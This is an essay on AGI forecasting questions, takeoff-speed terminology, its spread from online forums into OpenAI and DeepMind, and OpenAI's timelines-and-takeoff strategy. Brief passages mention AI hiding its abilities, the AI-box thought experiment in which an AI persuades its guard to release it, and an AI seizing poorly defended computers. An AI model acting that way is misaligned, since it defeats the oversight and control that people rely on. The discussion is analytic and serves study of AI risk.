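For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups, including 88 people who had attended a conference on the theory of AI. They didn't use the words "hard" and "soft" in the question. Instead, they asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists, then estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The mean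 for two years was 19%, so some respondents must have given far more than 10%. This question is much clearer than a choice between hard and soft, although it doesn't distinguish a takeoff of one week from one of twenty months.

### An Atari game and a model Ferrari

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide its outcome. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single AI system that can do four things:

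- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences that take common sense to understand;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
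- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", which rules out four specialised programs bundled together. Metaculus originally called such a system "artificial general intelligence". It later changed the question's title to "weakly general AI" but kept the four tests.

A second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send images and audio as well as text. It must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first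 attempt.

The median forecasts have moved like this:

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

By July 2026, about 1,800 people on Metaculus had forecast when the weaker milestone would be reached, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. About 1,900 had forecast the stronger milestone, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036.

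AI improved a great deal between December 2024 and October 2025, yet the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved nine months later. One likely reason is that the question also requires somebody to put one system through all four tests and announce the result. No company has much to gain from testing its system on an Atari game released in 1984. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, all but the game, according to Blockchain News.

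Even that count is debatable, because Metaculus's staff read the Loebner clause as requiring an adversarial test, with judges who set traps. On a separate Metaculus question about that clause, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. In December 2024 the question was closed to new forecasts but still unresolved.

### GPT-6 Astra against the criteria

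OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. (By coincidence, the July median for *weakly* general AI was exactly a year after Astra's release.)

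Here is how Astra does on the stronger Metaculus question:

| Clause | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | not shown; the evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Assemble the model Ferrari | not shown |
| MMLU, 90% average and 75% in each subject | very probably |
| APPS, 90% at the first attempt | probably |
| One unified system | yes for the exams; unclear once a robot is involved |

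The third and fourth rows are inferences. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so it would probably do well on older exams. For the first row, Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) relayed a report that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test in 2025, but passing a short test doesn't show that a model would pass a two-hour test with a determined judge. The second row is the main obstacle. The AGI Society's list of areas in which Astra has been tested ranges from cybersecurity to professional work but does not include robotics.

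So Astra hasn't met the criteria, but the clause it most clearly fails has little to do with what Brockman meant. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot arm would not meet them. The criteria are also too easy in places. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents. A model with those scores could meet the criteria if it learned to build the car and hold a long conversation, since no clause requires it to do a job reliably.

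Exact criteria don't remove every argument either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who writes "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" into a forecasting question therefore has to say which setup counts. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

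### From weakly general AI to superintelligence

Metaculus also has a question about takeoff, although the word isn't in the title. In *After a (weak) AGI is created*, casens (2021) asked how many months will pass between the weakly general system and the first superintelligent AI. A superintelligent AI must match or beat the best people at anything people could do in 2021, either by itself or through machines it designs. In November 2024, the median across 283 forecasters was 42.2 months. The combined forecast gave a 25% probability to less than about a year and nearly 11% to more than fifty years. By late October 2025, the median had fallen to 32.6 months, with 332 forecasters.

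A related Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created* (2020), covers the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. The median forecast was 19.1 months in February 2025 and 22.4 months that October, so forecasters seem to expect such an oracle somewhat before a superintelligent AI that acts.

These medians are hard to reconcile with the ones for general AI. Adding 32.6 months to the October 2025 median for weakly general AI gives June 2030. But the median for general AI in March 2026 was September 2032, according to a copy of the question kept by the Longterm Wiki. Taken at face value, these dates mean that forecasters expected an AI better than the best people at everything about two years before one that could assemble a model Ferrari, which the general AI question requires.

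Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and the two questions have different forecasters, so no single forecaster may have made this mistake. Still, it suggests that many people answer the question in the title without reading the detailed criteria. If so, the median reflects the criteria less closely when a platform words them more carefully.

### Markets on a "fast take-off"

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions, mostly for play money. The question *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires that a superintelligence appear within six months of the first AGI, and that a superintelligence be directly responsible for major social, political or environmental disruption within the same six months. A small group of traders gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2030.

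The second condition requires impact as well as speed. If a company went from AGI to superintelligence in a week but then kept the system locked up for half a year, the market would not resolve as a fast takeoff. The same would be true if an AI deliberately hid its abilities, one of the cases Yudkowsky worries about.

Manifold's *Will six months or fewer elapse* lets users decide what counts as weak AGI and superintelligence. They vote each month on whether weak AGI exists, and the poll specifies only that it doesn't need to handle physical objects. After "yes" first outnumbers "no", a similar poll about superintelligence must get a "yes" majority within six months, or the market resolves to "no". A third of respondents already believed weak AGI existed when the market opened.

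This market measures how quickly opinion changes. It could record a six-month takeoff after an impressive product launch and a wave of enthusiasm, even if AI had changed little. It could also record no takeoff if users held to a strict definition of "superintelligence".

A question based on Christiano's doubling test could be resolved without a poll, because statisticians publish figures for world output. But they also revise those figures, and a small revision could change the answer from "slow" to "fast".

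### What the experts answered

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *AI Timelines*, a summary from Open Philanthropy, puts the first survey's results at roughly a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. A slightly different wording, which only a minority of respondents saw, produced much later dates. The gap remained in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median of 2047. For machines that could do every *occupation*, the median was 2116, which is 69 years later even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

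AI Impacts also described the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked respondents how likely it was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. About half of the respondents gave it at least an even chance. These respondents could still expect AI to take over research very late, because the argument is only about what happens after that.

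The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. It also includes "superforecasters", people with unusually good records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar.)

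The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the "if". Given a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057, seven years later than the quoted date. The chance by 2039 also falls, from 25% to 20%. These estimates are rough because the panel's medians come from separate answers.

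The same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. That is well above the 20% or so they implied for AGI by 2039, which suggests that many of them think AI could transform the world without meeting this definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already had trouble with questions about what the panel would agree on. When it launched the panel, it asked members what share of their colleagues would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed this out.

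### Two decades apart

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. The gap between this forecast and the panel's 2050 figure is partly due to different definitions. The panel's AGI must be on sale, affordable and widely recognised, whereas a system hidden inside one company would meet the AI Futures Project's definition. The panel also had to allow for governments slowing AI down.

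That can't explain a twenty-year gap, though, because the AI Futures Project's milestone requires more skill than the other. Timing explains a little more, since the panel answered six months earlier, before METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed. Most of the rest is a real disagreement about whether automating AI research will quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found the same split in the panel's first results, with most forecasts falling far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

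The panel has predicted slower progress than occurred on questions that have since been resolved. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would take, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

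Murphy and colleagues also reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. This is a reason to expect the panel's next median to be earlier, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong, since an AI can be good at mathematics and software without being good at every office job.

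### Are the criteria worth having?

Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% yes, with only about seven traders. Its creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities on its own, might meet every criterion. Astra also shows the opposite problem, because the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari could delay a system that most people would call AGI from qualifying. Neither Metaculus median is much use for predicting when AI will change someone's working life.

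People still quote these forecasts without the criteria that define the event. *Timelines to AGI*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, collects forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The first is a 50% chance of "weak AGI" by 2027, credited to Metaculus, with no mention that the question's criteria include a test of understanding pronouns and an Atari game. It then lists the forecasts of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as if all three were about the same event.

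Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quoted a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 but replaced Metaculus's criteria with agreement among "industry experts". One trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in Metaculus's criteria, and another refused to bet because such experts are biased. The market's price of 29% therefore averaged answers to two questions, whether an AI would meet Metaculus's criteria and whether experts would agree that weak AGI had been reached.

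The argument for setting criteria is that a claim without them can't be shown to be wrong. Brockman's claim that AGI is here can't be tested, because he left the definition to his listeners. By contrast, the AI researcher Gary Marcus could answer Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up, at least eight of which an AI would have to complete. Redwood Research also set criteria for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, taking the term to mean AI that can advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would, and can do nearly all the remote scientific work in most fields. Anthropic might dispute that reading, but it would then have to explain what it had meant.

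Scoring forecasts can also change whose predictions seem credible. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies, whom many people had dismissed as salesmen, were only a little too optimistic. He could make this comparison only because these groups had made forecasts that could be checked.

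## The people, books and funders that carried the words out of the forums

The best-documented case of one of these words passing from a blog into an AI company is an email discussion of "hard takeoff" among OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016. They were reacting to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander had published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI announced its founding. OpenAI was then a non-profit that planned to share its work widely so that no single company would control advanced AI.

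Alexander argued that this plan made sense only if AI improved slowly. His example of the alternative, a hard takeoff, was an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In a hard takeoff, very little time would separate the first useful AI from one that nobody controlled, so there would be no point in giving everyone a copy. Sharing would also let a careless developer use a careful one's discoveries while the careful one was still testing.

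He credited the worry to Bostrom and others. But a takeoff of a month is only "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, and too long to be "hard" by Yudkowsky's 2001 definition or Vinge's 2005 definition. Alexander had defined a hard takeoff by an apparent jump in ability, with no limit on how long it could take.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Elon Musk the link and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem. Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI, forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

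The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange but blacks out the first sender's name. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) later printed it with Hassabis's name. When OpenAI (2024) defended itself against a lawsuit from Musk, it quoted Sutskever's conclusion in the main text of its post but left out the sentence about a hard takeoff. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* singled out that sentence.

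Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders, who used the term while deciding how much to publish. Sutskever may have learned it elsewhere, though. He used it three times without explaining it and Musk didn't ask what it meant, which suggests both men already knew it.

Other parts of the correspondence only resemble the forum debates. In June 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest, and in March 2016 Greg Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* saying that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check. Hanson had also expected many competing systems to restrain one another. But neither email mentions him, and people can easily think of a balance of power on their own.

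### DeepMind and its first funders

From 2006 the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) held conferences called Singularity Summits, and Hassabis spoke at the one in 2010. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the two companies, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his real aim was to get one minute with the investor Peter Thiel. His opening slide carried DeepMind's logo, the first public reference to the company. He spoke about neuroscience and argued that AI researchers should imitate the way the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, which has nothing to do with takeoff. The summit helped him reach a funder, but nothing in this account suggests that he picked up any vocabulary there.

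The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Such stories tend to become exaggerated, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, corrected one in reply to a forum post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that he had missed the first round and that his fund had ended up with about 1% of the company.

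Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, published his AI timeline on LessWrong, but the forum was not its source. In 2011 he told the site there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had arrived at the date more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He has kept the date, but The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now applies it to an AI that can do the mental work most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

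Legg gave his 2011 forecast in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, ran until 2013. Kruel asked outside experts the forum's questions, such as by what year they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly matching people at science and programming. He also asked Legg how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. Legg doubted the premise, because he thought the people who understood the system would probably scale it up first and that it would improve itself only afterwards.

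Hassabis himself used Vinge's word in June 2026, when he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back and see they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, AGI's impact would take a decade, which Vinge would have called a soft takeoff. We can't tell from the word alone where Hassabis got it, since Kurzweil's bestsellers had made it famous long before.

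### The readers of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book brought the subject to people who had never read the mailing lists. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and, in the same post, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman had both read it and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

Early that year, some months before OpenAI existed, Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that the book was the best thing he had seen on the topic and that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He added that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. This is the distinction between a hard and a soft takeoff, but he never used the word "takeoff", and he wrote "timeframe" where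 a forum regular would have written "timeline".

Altman did use "recursive self-improvement", in its older sense of software that improves itself. He called it a powerful force and gave it as a reason not to hold strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. He also described progress as a "double exponential", a curve on which the doubling time halves at regular intervals. Such a curve grows faster than an exponential but, unlike the k = 2 case of Good's loop, stays finite at every date.

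Someone copied both of Altman's posts to LessWrong as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, and was surprised that so few people had read them. In the second post, Altman proposed that regulators might require a human to approve each round of improvement in self-improving software. Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" of 2001 was a similar safeguard, though nothing shows that Altman knew of it. A passage a few lines later has a stronger link to Yudkowsky. Altman doubted that such rules would stop anything but accidents, because he saw people as the weak point, and he pointed readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made famous by playing an AI that tries to talk its human guard into letting it out.

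Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy; and, "especially", Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic. The posts are therefore good evidence that Altman got ideas from Bostrom and from people close to the forums. They are weaker evidence that the words spread, because he replaced most of them with his own.

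Many AI researchers rejected the book's argument. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex" in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The article added that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. Other readers took mainly a date from the book. Ian Hogarth, then a technology entrepreneur, wrote in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* that one of the things that stood out to him was that surveys of experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040. In 2023 the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce.

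### What Altman credited to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, noted that readers disagreed about how to take this. The compliment was also a taunt, because Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone.

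The *Spectator* also reports that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, but for his role in OpenAI it only repeats what Altman said. The founders' emails suggest one way both claims could be true. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so Yudkowsky may have contributed to OpenAI partly by helping its rival get started. None of this concerns vocabulary, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky doesn't prove that OpenAI inherited Yudkowsky's ideas about takeoff, though some people quote it as proof.

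### Grants, jobs and podcasts

Funders carried the word "timelines" out of the forums. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, published an early report, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, that referred readers to further material on "timelines for the development of advanced AI capabilities". The report used Müller and Bostrom's survey for the dates and Bostrom's book for the dangers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the work that put numbers on the forum words, including Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI would arrive and Davidson's measure of takeoff. In 2023 it ran an essay contest whose first question was the probability of AGI by 2043.

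Some people who wrote about takeoff and superintelligence also worked at OpenAI. Christiano was an employee there in 2018 when he published on his own blog *Takeoff speeds*, which defined slow takeoff in terms of economic growth. He left in 2021 and founded the research group from which METR later split off. Miles Brundage reviewed Bostrom's book for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He joined OpenAI in 2018 and left in 2024 to do independent research.

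Kokotajlo wrote scenarios on LessWrong before he joined OpenAI in 2022. After Altman told *The New York Times* to expect a "very slow takeoff", a reader asked Kokotajlo why his own forecast was the opposite of his employer's. He answered that many people at OpenAI were mistaken and that he hoped they would change their minds. Altman and Kokotajlo both used the word "takeoff" while working at the same company, but they disagreed about how fast it would be. Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 and started the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

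Podcast interviews spread looser uses of these terms. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg what an AI would have to do to count as human-level, and suggested finishing the game Minecraft or getting a perfect score on MMLU as possible tests. Legg began by saying that no single thing would settle it. In *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI*, an interview shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Labenz described the present as "maybe early phases of some sort of takeoff event". That can't be right on Bostrom's definition, because his takeoff starts only with human-level AI. Labenz seems to have meant that AI was speeding up and would be hard to stop.

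By 2023 the words were also coming back to the forums from the companies. The forum post *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees with Altman's remark that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination. The shared vocabulary let one reader disagree in a few words. That reader preferred the opposite, long timelines with a fast takeoff, mainly because it would leave more time to solve the technical problem and put less commercial pressure on companies to release unsafe systems.

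### The community as an object of study

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community produces and passes on knowledge. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety. They then analysed four ways the community develops and spreads its concepts: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

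Their main finding was that several overlapping communities had merged into one, whose practices reinforce one another. Someone might meet an idea on a forum, take career advice there, and then write a forecast that the next newcomer reads. In an abstract for a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Ahmed said that members have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures that they continue to contribute to the global debate about AI, and that their culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The study describes the routes but doesn't measure how much each one contributed, and it follows broad ideas rather than words such as "takeoff".

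Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. But Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue in which the Ahmed study appeared. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists also limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

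### Do the words bring their assumptions with them?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will take off at a single moment. They see AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species. They argue that advances in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption each happen at their own pace. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too.

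If AI could do every mental task in 2030, but organisations used it for only a fifth of them in 2040, takeoff as Davidson defines it would have ended in 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say in 2040 that most of the change was still to come. Naam's finding that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real jobs AI can complete gives their view some support. Their view is weakest for AI research itself, since an AI company can use its own system without waiting for hospitals or regulators to adapt. Their criticism also applies much more to FOOM, which depends on one machine in one place, than to Christiano's slow takeoff, which already involves the whole economy.

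Gebru and Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), arguing that the values behind much of the push for AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI. TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres say that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

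The history of the words supports part of this. The earliest dated use of "hard takeoff" is in a message to the Extropians list. In the post that Hassabis sent to Musk, Alexander argued that gains in intelligence are easy, partly because selective breeding for intelligence would work on people. He was not proposing such breeding, but this is the kind of reasoning that Gebru and Torres have in mind.

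The usual reply to people who dismiss a claim because of its history is that its origin doesn't decide whether it is true. Whether AI can speed up AI research depends on facts about AI research, and people can measure some of them whatever the Extropians believed. But this reply doesn't address the worry that the vocabulary steers attention. Kruel assumed that an AI would improve itself and asked Legg only how fast, so Legg had to go beyond the question to say that people might do the work.

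Critics also use these terms. *Superintelligence*, an Idle Words talk attacking what it calls the alarmist view of AI, explains Bostrom's argument as an "intelligence explosion" before trying to refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor need the word "superintelligence" to say what they reject. Hanson had been using "foom" this way since 2008.

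## Takeoff and timelines in the strategy documents of AI companies

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy document in which Altman used the forums' terms. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one and that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". A footnote sorted possible futures by short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations, which gave the company a safety argument for wanting AGI soon.

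Altman used "timelines" to mean the time until AGI and "takeoff speed" to mean the pace of progress from the first AGI to more powerful successors. He gave no numbers for either. He thanked people on both sides of the old argument over takeoff for reading drafts, including Christiano, Karnofsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI.

Altman had already made the same argument in January, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked him how far away AGI was. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he says that a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff is the safest, that it is the one he most hopes for, and that he thinks we are heading to it. The February footnote repeated the claim about safety but not the prediction. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI weighted its decisions towards a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff and tried to have "maximum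 impact in that world", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

### How an early start could slow the takeoff

Long timelines with a slow takeoff look even better, because people would get just as many years during takeoff and more before it. So the argument works only if a slow takeoff becomes harder to get as time passes. In a footnote, Altman gave two reasons to think so: coordination seemed easier with short timelines, and there would be less "compute overhang".

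A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody can yet use well, so a new method could exploit all of it at once. In an example with invented numbers, AGI needs a training run of 1 unit of compute and superintelligence needs a run of 100. The largest run anyone can afford reaches 1 unit in 2028 and grows tenfold every two years.

| | AGI | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
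| Someone finds the method in 2028 | 2028 | 2032 | four years |
| Someone finds the method in 2032 | 2032 | 2032 | months at most |
| Someone finds it in 2028, and investors then pay for tenfold growth every year | 2028 | 2030 | two years |

In the first row, superintelligence arrives in 2032 whether or not the method is found early, but finding it early gives people four years to study AGI first. The third row is less reassuring because early success attracts money. People still get two years with AGI, but superintelligence arrives two years sooner than it would have if nobody had found the method until 2032.

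The third row is closer to what happened. OpenAI had expected a shortage of computing power to hold takeoff back, and then spent heavily to end the shortage. According to Long Yue of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Altman recalled in July 2026 that most cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers had called OpenAI crazy when it first asked them for huge amounts of computing power. By August he was calling the effort probably the most expensive infrastructure project in history.

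The overhang argument is a strong objection to a pause in which governments ban large training runs but factories keep making chips. Unused computing power would pile up, and the first company to train a model after the ban could make a big jump. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid this. It might even be easier to enforce, since advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain with few companies.

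In 2008, Yudkowsky worried about a different kind of overhang when he imagined an AI taking over badly defended computers across the internet. Those computers exist whether AGI comes early or late, so reducing the overhang in a company's own data centres doesn't remove this kind.

### Is a year during takeoff worth more than a year before it?

Even if developing AI sooner slows the takeoff, haste makes sense only if the time gained during the takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. There is a decent case that it is, because safety researchers can run experiments on powerful systems only once those systems exist, regulators usually respond to things that have already happened, and the public adapts to products it can use.

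In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used "burning timeline" to mean speeding up the AI field and so leaving safety researchers less time before superintelligence. A chatbot could do this even if it harmed nobody. Within a year, forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, safety researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

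He then tried to give better arguments than those OpenAI had published. One extended the overhang argument from unused chips to undiscovered algorithms. It concerned the time between an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not. If researchers have already found most of the good algorithms by the time the first AI exists, it can improve only by getting more hardware, and somebody would notice it ordering a billion-dollar computer. If they haven't, it could find the algorithms itself and improve on the machines it already has.

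Another of his arguments assumed that the careful companies were two years ahead. They could use that lead to slow down now, when researchers can only study how to stop chatbots from saying bad words, or save it for the period just before AI becomes dangerous.

Alexander doubted that any of this would work in practice. OpenAI had not kept its lead, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months. The safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. The plan also required companies that had raced for years to become cautious when they had the most to lose by slowing down.

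He also noticed that OpenAI was not following the policy that its argument for a gradual transition supported. A company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

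Others objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Companies can make AGI arrive sooner, but the pace afterwards may depend mostly on the technology. One forum reader illustrated this with made-up numbers. If a fast takeoff is coming whatever companies do, speeding up cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs largely set the pace, speeding up raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with speeding up and 3% without it. But almost all of that difference comes from the assumed 50%. If that figure were 4%, speeding up would lower the overall chance from 3% to 2%.

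In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Under such a limit, takeoff would be slow by agreement, and short timelines would no longer be needed to make it slow.

Soares later published his comments on Altman's draft in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He didn't expect the gradual release of products to help much in "slowing down or smoothing out a foom", because he expected a sharp change unrelated to release schedules. Altman left that passage unchanged. Soares also questioned the word "avoid" in the draft's statement that OpenAI had to deploy weaker systems to avoid a situation with only one chance to get things right, and Altman changed it to "minimize". Soares thought Altman had reworded the draft to make room for other views without moving much towards them.

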